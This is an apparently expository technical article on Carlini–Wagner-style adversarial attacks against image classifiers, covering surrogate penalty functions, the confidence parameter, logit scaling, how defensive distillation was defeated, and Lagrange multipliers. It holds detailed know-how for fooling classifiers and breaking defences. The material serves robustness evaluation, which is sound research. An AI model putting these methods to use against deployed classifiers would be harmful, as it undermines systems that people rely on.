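# Penalty terms and adaptive multipliers in Carlini–Wagner-style adversarial attacks

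## The attack as a constrained optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input, most famously an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the output of an otherwise accurate image classifier. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that computes such changes. Researchers use attacks largely to measure robustness, since a model is less robust if a smaller change can produce an error. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that does so. Carlini–Wagner-style attacks, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, do this by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty that stays positive while the classifier is still right. The weighted penalty replaces the constraint that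 the classifier must be wrong, which gradient descent cannot handle directly.

### Classifiers, perturbations and distances

The classifier takes an image as a vector x of pixel intensities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For Inception v3, an image network that many attack papers use as a target, x has 268,203 coordinates, since the input is 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels. The network computes one score, called a logit, for each class, z_1(x) to z_K(x). The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one and that people read as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, arg max_k z_k(x). Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the probabilities give the same prediction.

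The attack adds a perturbation δ, a vector with the same number of coordinates as x. The sum x + δ must still be an image, so every coordinate has to stay between 0 and 1 (the "box constraint"). A stored image also allows only 256 levels per pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ignore this restriction while optimising and round at the end. If rounding makes the adversarial example worse, they improve it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time.

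Four distances are in common use for the size of δ:

- L0 counts the coordinates that changed.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The perturbation δ = (0.24, 0.32) has L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms of 2, 0.56, 0.4 and 0.32, respectively. A small L0 norm means that the attack changed few pixels, perhaps drastically, while a small L∞ norm means that it may have changed every pixel, but only slightly. None of these norms matches human perception well, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. They use L0, L2 and L∞ mainly because earlier work did.

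The attacks discussed here assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient of any logit with respect to the input. This worst-case assumption suits a test of robustness. It is also relevant in practice, since an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original model.

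An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular class t. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

### Two ways to pose the problem

Write y for the correct class and D for the chosen distance. The minimum-distance problem is then:

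minimise D(x, x + δ) over δ,

subject to arg max_k z_k(x + δ) ≠ y,

and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

where d is the number of coordinates. For a targeted attack the first constraint becomes arg max_k z_k(x + δ) = t. A perturbed input that meets both constraints is a feasible point.

The fixed-budget problem takes a maximum distance ε as given:

find any δ with arg max_k z_k(x + δ) ≠ y,

subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε,

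and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

In practice, a fixed-budget attack usually pushes the classifier's loss as high as it can within the allowed distance and then checks whether the label has changed.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, observe that solving the minimum-distance problem amounts to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε at once. Let d* be the minimum distance for an image and δ* a perturbation that attains it. If ε is at least d*, then δ* lies within the budget and solves the fixed-budget problem. If ε is smaller than d*, the fixed-budget problem has no solution, because any solution would be closer than the minimum distance. A fixed-budget run only tests whether a solution exists for one ε, so recovering d* would take a series of runs at different budgets.

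The robustness–perturbation curve plots the share of test inputs whose minimum distance exceeds ε against ε. Suppose five images have minimum distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, where the distance of 0 means that the model misclassifies the image without any perturbation. Then accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.3 and 40% at ε = 0.45. The attack success rate at each budget ε is 100% minus the accuracy.

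The whole curve matters because the curves of two models can cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They used AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks that evaluates one budget at a time. When they moved ε away from its customary value, 17 of the models shifted by five or more places under the L2 distance.

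### A two-pixel example

A case small enough to draw makes the geometry plain. It is convenient to describe success through the margin g, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. The attack succeeds once g has fallen to zero or below. Take an input with two pixels, both at 0.5, and a linear classifier for which

g(δ) = 2 − w·δ, with w = (3, 4).

Without a perturbation, the margin is 2 and the prediction is correct. The feasible perturbations satisfy 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ ≥ 2, which defines a half-plane whose edge is perpendicular to w.

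The closest point in L2 is where a growing circle around the origin first touches this line. The radius there is perpendicular to the line, so δ* must be a multiple of w. Setting δ* = s(3, 4) and requiring the margin to be zero gives 25s = 2, so s = 0.08 and δ* = (0.24, 0.32), at distance 0.4. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this orthogonal projection for linear classifiers in general, as w times the initial margin divided by the squared length of w. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, so *DeepFool* lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross the line, which here would bring the distance to 0.408.

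With a fixed budget of ε = 0.3, an attacker can perturb the input by the full 0.3 along w, which lowers the margin by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The margin is still 0.5, so the attack fails, as it does for every budget below 0.4.

The smallest perturbation depends on which distance is used. Under L∞, the growing shape is a square, which first touches the line at (2/7, 2/7), at a distance of about 0.286. Under L1, it is a diamond, and the smallest perturbation changes only the pixel with the larger coefficient, giving δ = (0, 0.5) at a distance of 0.5.

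The box constraint has not affected the solution so far, because 0.5 + 0.24 and 0.5 + 0.32 are both below 1. If the second pixel had started at 0.8, with the same margin function, it could have risen by only 0.2. The first pixel would then have had to rise more to compensate, and the smallest valid perturbation in L2 would have been (0.4, 0.2), with norm 0.447.

### Why gradient descent cannot use the constraint

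A real network offers no such formula, and gradient descent can't use the misclassification test to search for δ because the test's gradient is zero wherever it exists. The test is constant on either side of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary. In the example, the margin drops from 2 at the origin to 1.3 at δ = (0.1, 0.1), but the test returns "still correct" at both points. The distance term doesn't help either, since it is already at its minimum when δ = 0. An attack therefore needs a surrogate that changes gradually as the input approaches the boundary, and the margin is an obvious candidate.

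Even with a usable gradient, the problem is difficult when the feasible set is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The half-plane in the example is convex because there are only two classes. With more classes, the region where a linear classifier predicts y is a convex polyhedron, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, and the feasible set is everything outside it, which is generally not convex. For example, if inputs lie along a line and the classifier predicts y between 0.3 and 0.6 and other classes on either side, the points 0.2 and 0.7 are both misclassified, but their midpoint, 0.45, is not.

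For a linear model, one can find the smallest adversarial perturbation by computing the distance to each face of the polyhedron that bounds the original class and taking the minimum. A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, and there is no comparable list of faces to check. A descent method may therefore stop at one part of the boundary when a closer part lies in another direction.

The fixed-budget problem differs in that its constraints are easy to enforce by projection, which moves a point to the nearest member of a set. Projecting δ onto an L2 ball of radius ε means multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ exceeds ε. For an L∞ ball, it means clipping each coordinate to between −ε and ε. Clipping also enforces the box constraint. A fixed-budget attack can therefore alternate gradient steps with projections back into the allowed region, which is called projected gradient descent.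 It may still miss a misclassification that exists, because the network's loss is not convex.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) note in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a constraint on the model's prediction has no simple projection. Projecting the original image onto the set of misclassified images means finding the nearest misclassified image, which is the same minimum-distance problem the attack already has to solve.

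### Every attack gives an upper bound

No practical method is guaranteed to solve the problem exactly for a deep network. Any feasible point that an attack finds gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, but closer adversarial examples may exist. If the attack returns 0.7 where the true minimum is 0.4, the model will look robust at every distance in between. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within a given radius. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as sound but much harder, and add that every attempt up to then had relied on approximations.

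The error can be large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average L2 perturbation, relative to the length of the image vector, for a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their own attack, DeepFool, needed 0.20. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, needed 1.0, so anyone relying on it would have thought the network five times as robust. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which its inventors designed for speed and for the L∞ distance. It also used one step size for the whole test set, large enough to change the label of 90% of the images. Measured in L∞, the gap narrows to 0.10 against 0.26, still a factor of 2.6.

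A weak attack can also distort the evaluation of a defence. Carlini and Wagner, in the slides for their talk about their paper, called robustness against weak attacks "useless". When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on fast-gradient examples, the fast gradient method overstated the effect of the training. DeepFool detected a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data, but the fast gradient method did not. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% in its original evaluation. Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded against it on every image they tried.

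Sometimes an attack performs poorly because of its code rather than its method. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*. They found programming errors in five places, and some implementations of the same attack gave markedly different results. They also note that many implementations return the last perturbation, even when an earlier one was smaller.

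### The first penalty attack

The idea of trading the constraint for a penalty is as old as the problem. Szegedy and colleagues stated the task as a targeted minimum-distance problem and then, finding it too hard to solve as it stood, minimised

c · D(x, x + δ) + loss_t(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

Here loss_t is the cross-entropy for the target class, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to t. It falls smoothly as that probability rises, so gradient-based methods can minimise it. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps each variable within fixed limits. It chose c by line search, solving the problem again for each value. According to the paper, the method would be exact for a convex loss but is only approximate for a neural network.

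In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) report that the L-BFGS attack finds adversarial examples reliably, but that its inner optimisation required too much computation to make training networks on them practical. In the DeepFool paper's timings, the attack took more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool, and its perturbations were slightly larger.

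Szegedy and colleagues (2013) put the weight c on the distance, whereas Carlini and Wagner minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), with the weight on f, their surrogate for misclassification. Dividing the 2013 objective by c turns it into D + (1/c) · loss_t, so a large weight in one paper corresponds to a small weight in the other. With c on the distance, raising it shrinks the perturbation until the attack fails, so the closest success should come from the largest c that still works, although the 2013 paper specifies the minimum c. With c on f, the search is for the smallest c that still causes misclassification.

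## Replacing the misclassification test with a differentiable function

In the objective D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), the sign of f must show whether the attack has succeeded, and the gradient of f must lead toward success from an image that the network still classifies correctly. For targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner require that f(x + δ) ≤ 0 if and only if the network classifies x + δ as the target t, so the constraint f(x + δ) ≤ 0 describes the same feasible set as the original test. If f could fall to zero while the network still predicted some other class, the attack would report false successes. If f could stay positive after the network had switched to t, the attack would pass over valid adversarial examples and return one farther from x than necessary.

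The condition says nothing about the gradient, though, and most of the difference between good and bad surrogates turns out to lie there.

### The seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner's paper lists seven functions. Below, p_k is the softmax probability of class k, z_k is its logit, and "max p_i" and "max z_i" run over all classes except t. The cross-entropy loss_t is −log p_t. The softplus function, log(1 + e^u), is a smooth version of max(0, u) and equals log 2 at u = 0, so two of the formulas subtract log 2.

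| | Formula as printed | f ≤ 0 when | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −loss_t + 1 | p_t ≤ 1/e, about 0.37 | No, the sign is wrong |
| f2 | max(0, max p_i − p_t) | p_t is the highest | Yes |
| f3 | softplus(max p_i − p_t) − log 2 | p_t is the highest | Yes |
| f4 | max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | p_t ≥ 0.5 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | undefined | No |
| f6 | max(0, max z_i − z_t) | z_t is the highest | Yes |
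| f7 | softplus(max z_i − z_t) − log 2 | z_t is the highest | Yes |

(At an exact tie, f2, f3, f6 and f7 are zero although the prediction is ambiguous. This makes no practical difference.)

As printed, f1 equals 1 + log p_t, so minimising it lowers the target's probability. Reversing the sign gives loss_t − 1, but this reaches zero at p_t = 0.37, when another class may have probability 0.45. Subtracting log 2 instead of 1 moves the threshold to 0.5. In f5, 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined for every value of p_t. The obvious repair is −log(2p_t), which is zero at p_t = 0.5.

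If the target's probability is above 0.5, the network must predict the target, so f4 is zero only when the attack has succeeded. But f4 can also stay positive after the attack has succeeded. If the probabilities are 0.40 for the target and 0.35 and 0.25 for two other classes, the network already predicts the target, but f4 is still 0.1. With ten classes, the network can predict the target at a probability only slightly above 0.1. The repaired versions of f1 and f5 have the same weakness.

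Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, admits that two equations in the list are wrong and that rescaling by a constant fixes them, but he doesn't identify the equations or give the corrected versions. He left the original paper uncorrected because he regards a paper as a record of its time. The repairs above turn f1 and f5 into the same function, loss_t − log 2, so they can't both match what the experiments used. The code for f1 cannot have used the printed formula, because an attack that lowers the target's probability would not have achieved the success rate that the original paper reports.

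### The comparison on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested the candidate functions on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each instance, they used binary search to try 20 values of the weight c, and for each value they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each coordinate. With 200,000 gradient steps per instance, a failure is unlikely to be due to too little computation.

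In the average case, the target is a random incorrect class. For the results below, the attack also uses a change of variables. It writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1.

| Surrogate | Success rate | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| f6, hinge on the logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| f1, cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2, hinge on the probabilities | 44% | not comparable |

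Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its mean distance was 25% larger than that of the hinge on the logits. The comparison between f2 and f6 is more informative. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so f2 and f6 are zero for exactly the same images, and an ideal optimiser would find the same closest adversarial example with either. But f2 failed on more than half of the instances. Its mean distance is not comparable with the other two because it covers only the instances on which it succeeded, which are probably the easier ones.

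The failures reflect poor optimisation, not the network's robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attack with no limit on distance should succeed on every input, and one that does not is failing as an optimiser. Here, f6 found an adversarial example for every instance, which confirms that such examples existed where the other functions failed.

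The distances are best used to rank the surrogates. The same paper reports a mean distance of only 1.76 for the finished L2 attack on MNIST, also with random targets.

### Why probabilities defeat a constant weight

The two-pixel linear classifier from the previous section shows what goes wrong. Its margin is g = 2 − w·δ with w = (3, 4), and moving a distance s in the direction of w reduces the margin to 2 − 5s. With only two classes, the wrong one is also the target. A margin of 2 is small for a confident network, so we multiply both logits by 7. The predictions stay the same and the closest adversarial example is still at s = 0.4, but the margin at the clean image is now 14. The target's probability there is 1/(1 + e^14), or about 8 in ten million.

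With the hinge on the logits, the attack minimises

s² + c · max(0, 14 − 35s).

As the attack moves toward the boundary, the distance term raises the objective with a slope of 2s, which reaches 0.8 when the attack gets there. The hinge lowers the objective with a constant slope of 35c. If c is above 0.8/35, about 0.023, the attack therefore reaches the boundary and stops there, because the hinge becomes flat.

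With f4, the slope in favour of movement is 35c · p_t(1 − p_t). It is about 0.00003c at the clean image. At the boundary, where p_t is 0.5, it is 8.75c, some 300,000 times larger. If c = 100, the attack stalls at s = 0.0015, where this slope balances that of the distance term. The objective is about 50 there and only 0.16 at the adversarial example, so the minimum is in the right place. Gradient descent can't reach it, because just beyond the stalling point f4 is almost flat while the distance term rises.

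The attack gets past the flat stretch only if c exceeds about 720, more than 30,000 times the value that is enough with the hinge. But at that weight, the slope of the penalty near the boundary is nearly 8,000 times the slope of the distance. This does little harm in the linear example, because the direction that lowers f4 fastest is also the shortest way to the boundary. In a real network the two directions generally differ, and an attack with such a large weight follows the direction that lowers f4 fastest and all but ignores the distance.

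Carlini and Wagner measured the same imbalance on real networks. The average gradient was about 2^−20 around the clean image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. For the penalty to balance the distance term, its weight c has to be roughly the inverse of the gradient. The attack therefore needs a c of about 10^6 to leave the clean image but about 2 near the boundary, and no constant suits both. The average c that the search selected for f4 was about 10^6, which matches the value needed to leave the clean image. Logits don't have this problem because they change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so their gradient stays about the same size.

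Carlini and Wagner also apply the argument to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. In a targeted attack with two classes, the slope of −log p_t with respect to the gap is 1 − p_t. In exact arithmetic, this is almost 1 at the clean image and 0.5 at the boundary, so a constant weight should work tolerably well. An early version of the paper gives an explanation that fits better, which is that the attack can keep lowering the cross-entropy by moving much farther from the clean image, so it ends at adversarial examples that are strong but distant.

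The vanishing slope is a problem for cross-entropy in untargeted attacks, which raise the loss of the correct class y. The slope is 1 − p_y, which is tiny when the network confidently predicts y. The fast gradient sign method is less affected because it uses only the gradient's signs, which stay the same until the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

### Hinge, unclipped margin, logistic loss and cross-entropy

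Functions of the logits still differ in how they behave after the attack has succeeded. The unclipped margin g keeps falling as the target's lead grows, so a large weight pushes the attack ever deeper into the target class. The hinge, max(0, g), stays at zero past the boundary, so it stops pushing there. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^g), which is f7 without its constant, lies between the two. Its slope is close to 1 when the attack is far from success, 0.5 at the boundary, and approaches zero beyond it.

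The two-pixel example with its original logits shows how much this matters when c is too large. The true minimum distance is 0.4, and the attack minimises the squared distance plus c times the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Smallest c that reaches the boundary | Distance at twice that c |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Unclipped margin | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Logistic loss | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The hinge is an exact penalty because every weight c from 0.16 upwards gives the right answer, whereas the unclipped margin and the logistic loss each require one exact weight. An error in c therefore matters less with the hinge, though if c is very large, the penalty still dominates the descent and the distance has little influence.

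The hinge has a kink at g = 0, where it is not differentiable. Gradient descent tends to cross back and forth there, because only the distance term acts on one side and the penalty dominates on the other. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) therefore uses the logistic loss, which is differentiable everywhere as a function of the margin. It compares this loss with the hinge max(0, 1 + g), which it attributes to Carlini and Wagner. That hinge reaches zero only when the correct class's logit is at least 1 below the highest rival logit, whereas f6 has no such offset. Even with the logistic loss, the objective can still have corners, because the margin itself has one wherever two rival classes tie for the highest logit.

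With two classes, cross-entropy and logistic loss are the same function. With more, cross-entropy for the target is

log(1 + Σ e^(z_i − z_t)), summed over all i ≠ t,

while the logistic loss keeps only the largest term of the sum. Cross-entropy thus lowers every rival at once, in proportion to its probability. The margin-based functions act on the strongest rival alone, which is the only one that decides whether the attack has succeeded. If nine rivals have the same logit as the target, the margin is zero and the attack is already at the boundary, but the cross-entropy is log 10, or about 2.3, well above the log 2 that marks the boundary with two classes. No single value of cross-entropy corresponds to success when there are more than two classes.

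### The confidence parameter κ

Sometimes an attacker wants a deeper misclassification than the closest one. For their final L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner replace f6 with

f(x + δ) = max(max z_i − z_t, −κ), again over i ≠ t.

When κ = 0, this function is f6. When κ is positive, the function keeps decreasing after the prediction has changed, and becomes flat only when the target's logit exceeds every other class's by at least κ. The target is then at least e^κ times as probable as any other class.

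The extra confidence increases the distance. In the two-pixel example, the attack has to bring the margin to −κ, so the distance is (2 + κ)/5, which rises from 0.4 at κ = 0 to 0.6 at κ = 1 and 0.8 at κ = 2. A run with a positive κ therefore overstates the minimum distance, and Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they measure robustness.

In return, the attacker gets transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example for one model to fool another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, generated adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The share that transferred rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%. When the second model was defensively distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. An example that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may well lie on the correct side of another's, but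 this is less likely if the example is far inside the target class.

These values of κ are specific to those MNIST networks, because κ is measured in logits and the scale of logits is partly arbitrary.

### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes neither its predictions nor its closest adversarial examples. The margin and its gradient become 100 times larger at every point, so the weight needed to balance the margin against the distance is 100 times smaller. In the two-pixel example, the smallest c for the hinge drops from 0.16 to 0.0016. A fixed κ also loses most of its effect. After scaling, κ = 1 requires a lead equivalent to only 0.01 in the original logits, so it raises the distance from 0.4 to 0.402 instead of 0.6.

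This is mainly a nuisance for a surrogate built on logits, because a search over c that covers enough orders of magnitude will find the new weight. But an attack that starts from a fixed weight, or has only a few hundred steps to adapt it, may do badly on one network and well on another that makes identical predictions.

The rescaling does much more harm to probabilities. After it, the gap at the clean image is 200, and the target's probability is about 10^−87. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, because the smallest positive number it can represent is about 10^−45. The gradient is also zero, so a larger c does not help.

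### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation produces this kind of rescaling as a by-product. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating, so a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs the second at T = 1.

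During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger in order to produce confident probabilities. At T = 1, the division has no effect and the logits remain large. When Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST with T = 100, the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. In most cases, the distilled network's probabilities for all classes but the predicted one rounded to zero.

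This stopped the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises cross-entropy. In exact arithmetic its gradient would not have vanished, as the slope of 1 − p_t shows. But a program that computes the probability first and then takes its logarithm has to multiply 1/p_t by the derivative of p_t, and the product is useless once both p_t and its derivative have rounded to zero. Athalye and colleagues later used the term "shattered gradients" for missing or incorrect gradients, including those caused accidentally by numerical instability. They are one form of gradient masking, in which a model has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on shattered gradients or similar obstacles. They broke six of the seven completely.

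According to Carlini and Wagner, L-BFGS works again if the attacker either divides the logits by T before applying the softmax, which undoes the rescaling, or replaces cross-entropy with the logit-based surrogate. In the original evaluation on MNIST, an existing attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. When Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran their L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean adversarial distance was −0.05, so raising the temperature had made the older attacks fail without moving adversarial examples farther from the original inputs.

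With random targets, however, the mean L2 distance was larger on the distilled networks than on the ordinary ones, rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is fair given how small a distance of 0.60 is, but the distance on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled.

Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner say that they cannot explain why. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels at a time to keep the L0 distance small, has a version that uses logits, but it also failed on these networks. It gives equal importance to changes in all logits, so it will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance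 of becoming the prediction. Larger logits magnify such irrelevant differences. The margin avoids this problem because it compares the target's logit only with the largest logit among the other classes.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Dividing by T works if the attacker knows T. A more general remedy is to divide the margin by another difference between logits of the same network, so that any common factor cancels. Rony and colleagues do this in ALMA, their augmented Lagrangian attack, with a ratio that they call DLR+:

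DLR+(z, y) = (z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

The maximum is over all classes except the correct class y, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. DLR+ is a slightly modified form of the difference-of-logits ratio, which AutoAttack uses with the opposite sign because it maximises its loss. The denominator is positive unless the top three logits tie, so DLR+ is negative exactly when some other class has a higher logit than y. This is the same misclassification constraint that the plain margin expresses.

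If the logits are 6, 4 and 1 and the first belongs to the correct class, DLR+ is (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 200/500, which is still 0.4, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the value either. Because neither change affects DLR+ at any input, its gradient with respect to the input and the weight that an attack needs also stay the same.

The ratio can't exceed 1, because the gap between the highest and second-highest logits is never larger than the gap between the highest and the third. It equals 1 when the second and third tie, so it is a poor measure of confidence: logits of 6, 4 and 4 give the same value as 60, 4 and 4. The ratio has no lower limit. If the correct class has a logit of −4 and the top three logits are 6, 4 and 1, the ratio is −2.

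The denominator also changes the direction of descent. Reducing the third-highest logit enlarges the denominator, so an attack can lower DLR+ without bringing the input closer to misclassification. With logits of 6, 4 and 1, the slope of DLR+ is 0.12 with respect to the first logit, −0.2 with respect to the second and 0.08 with respect to the third. When the second and third logits tie, the slope with respect to the first is zero, so the gradient does not directly push the correct class's logit down. The formula needs at least three classes, and its gradient jumps whenever the classes it refers to change rank.

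The ratio also does not repair gradients that are useless for other reasons, such as a random or non-differentiable step inside the network. It cancels only a factor that all logits share, so a distortion that stretches large logits more than small ones would change the ratio while preserving every prediction. The right penalty weight also depends on more than the scale of the logits. Rony and colleagues note that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images as well as between models, and a factor common to all of a network's logits cannot explain differences between images on the same network.

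## What the penalty weight means and when the relaxation is exact

The right weight differs between images because it depends on how far away the decision boundary is and how quickly the margin falls near it. In optimisation theory, the Lagrange multiplier describes this dependence. It is determined by the constrained problem and does not depend on which penalty an attacker chooses.

### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

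Write D(δ) for the distance, so that the attack has to minimise D(δ) subject to g(δ) ≤ 0, and write D* for the minimum. The Lagrangian adds the margin to the distance with a weight λ ≥ 0:

L(δ, λ) = D(δ) + λ · g(δ).

This is the penalty objective with the unclipped margin as its surrogate. For a fixed λ, let q(λ) be the smallest value of L over all perturbations. q(λ) can't exceed D*, because at the closest adversarial example the distance is D* and the margin term is zero or negative. Every λ therefore gives a lower bound on D*. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the highest lower bound, and the difference between that bound and D* is the duality gap.

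For the two-pixel classifier with squared L2 distance, L = ‖δ‖² + λ(2 − w·δ). Setting the gradient to zero gives δ = λw/2, which has length 2.5λ and margin 2 − 12.5λ. Substituting it back gives q(λ) = 2λ − 6.25λ². This is largest at λ = 0.16, where it equals 0.16, the square of the true minimum distance of 0.4. The duality gap is zero and the multiplier is λ* = 0.16. (That the multiplier and the squared distance are the same number is a coincidence, since rescaling the logits would change only the multiplier.)

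A proof of robustness needs a lower bound on the minimum distance. The dual value q(λ) provides one only if the minimum over δ is global, and finding the global minimum for a deep network is another non-convex problem. Rony and colleagues warn that solving the dual explicitly may be intractable or unstable when the problem is not convex.

### The trade-off curve

Let v(u) be the smallest distance that brings the margin down to u. In the two-pixel example,

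v(u) = (2 − u)²/25 for u ≤ 2.

The curve is zero at u = 2 because the clean image already has that margin, and it reaches D* = 0.16 at u = 0. Its slope at u = 0 is −4/25 = −0.16, so λ* = −v′(0).

The same relation holds whenever δ* minimises L(δ, λ*) and has a margin of zero. Any δ with a margin of at most u then satisfies

D(δ) + λ*u ≥ D(δ) + λ*g(δ) ≥ D*,

and therefore v(u) ≥ v(0) − λ*u. The trade-off curve never drops below the straight line with slope −λ* that touches it at u = 0. If the curve is smooth there, the curve and the line must have the same slope.

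The multiplier is thus the rate at which the squared distance increases as the margin decreases. At this rate, pushing the margin 0.1 below zero in the example would add 0.016 to the squared distance. The actual increase is 0.0164, slightly more because the curve gets steeper.

For squared L2 distance, the multiplier also has a simple formula. As long as no pixel of the solution is at the limit of its range, the gradient of the distance, 2δ*, must cancel λ* times the gradient of the margin. This gives

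λ* = 2d*/‖∇g(δ*)‖,

where d* is the ordinary, unsquared minimum distance. In the example, 2 × 0.4/5 = 0.16. If the boundary is twice as far away and the margin falls half as fast, the multiplier is four times as large. This probably explains why, as Rony and colleagues observed in their 2018 paper, models often need a higher weight after adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples in order to move its boundary away from the data.

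The box constraint can also raise the multiplier. In the earlier variant where the second pixel starts at 0.8, that pixel is already at its limit in the solution, (0.4, 0.2). Only the first pixel can reduce the margin further, so λ* is 2 × 0.4/3, or about 0.27, instead of 0.16. Images with many pixels near black or white may therefore need a larger weight even on the same network.

### Four relaxations of the two-pixel problem

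An attacker who knew λ* could use it as the weight, but λ* depends on the solution, which the attack has not yet found. A useful relaxation must therefore tolerate errors in the weight. The table gives the exact minimiser of each of four relaxed objectives for the two-pixel classifier. The correct solution has a distance of 0.4 and a margin of zero.

| Relaxed objective | Weight | Distance | Remaining margin |
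|---|---|---|---|
| ‖δ‖² + c · max(0, g) | c = 0.08 | 0.2 | 1 |
| | c = 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| | c ≥ 0.16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| ‖δ‖ + c · max(0, g) | c < 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| | c > 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| ‖δ‖² + (ρ/2) · max(0, g)² | ρ = 1 | 0.370 | 0.148 |
| | ρ = 100 | 0.3997 | 0.0016 |
| ‖δ‖² − t · log(−g) | t = 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| | t = 0.001 | 0.401 | −0.006 |

**The hinge.** Below c = 0.16, the hinge has the same minimiser as the Lagrangian with λ = c, and the classifier is still right there. From 0.16 upwards, the minimiser stays on the boundary, because moving back would add more penalty than it saved in distance. Nocedal and Wright give the general result in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on numerical optimisation. Under standard conditions, a strict local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimiser of the hinge-penalised objective for every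 weight above the largest multiplier. (The logistic loss needed twice the weight in the previous section because its slope at the boundary is half the hinge's.)

**Unsquared distance.** If the distance is not squared, moving a distance s along w gives the objective s + c(2 − 5s), which is linear until the attack reaches the boundary. If c is below 0.2, the objective rises with s and the best perturbation is zero. If c is above 0.2, the objective falls and the solution is at the boundary. At exactly c = 0.2, every point from the clean image to the boundary is equally good. This threshold is the inverse of the margin's gradient, 1/5, which matches Carlini and Wagner's condition that c must exceed the inverse of the gradient before the attack can leave the clean image. With a squared distance, the slope of the distance term is zero at the clean image, so any positive c moves the attack away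 from it, but if c is too small, the attack stops before the boundary.

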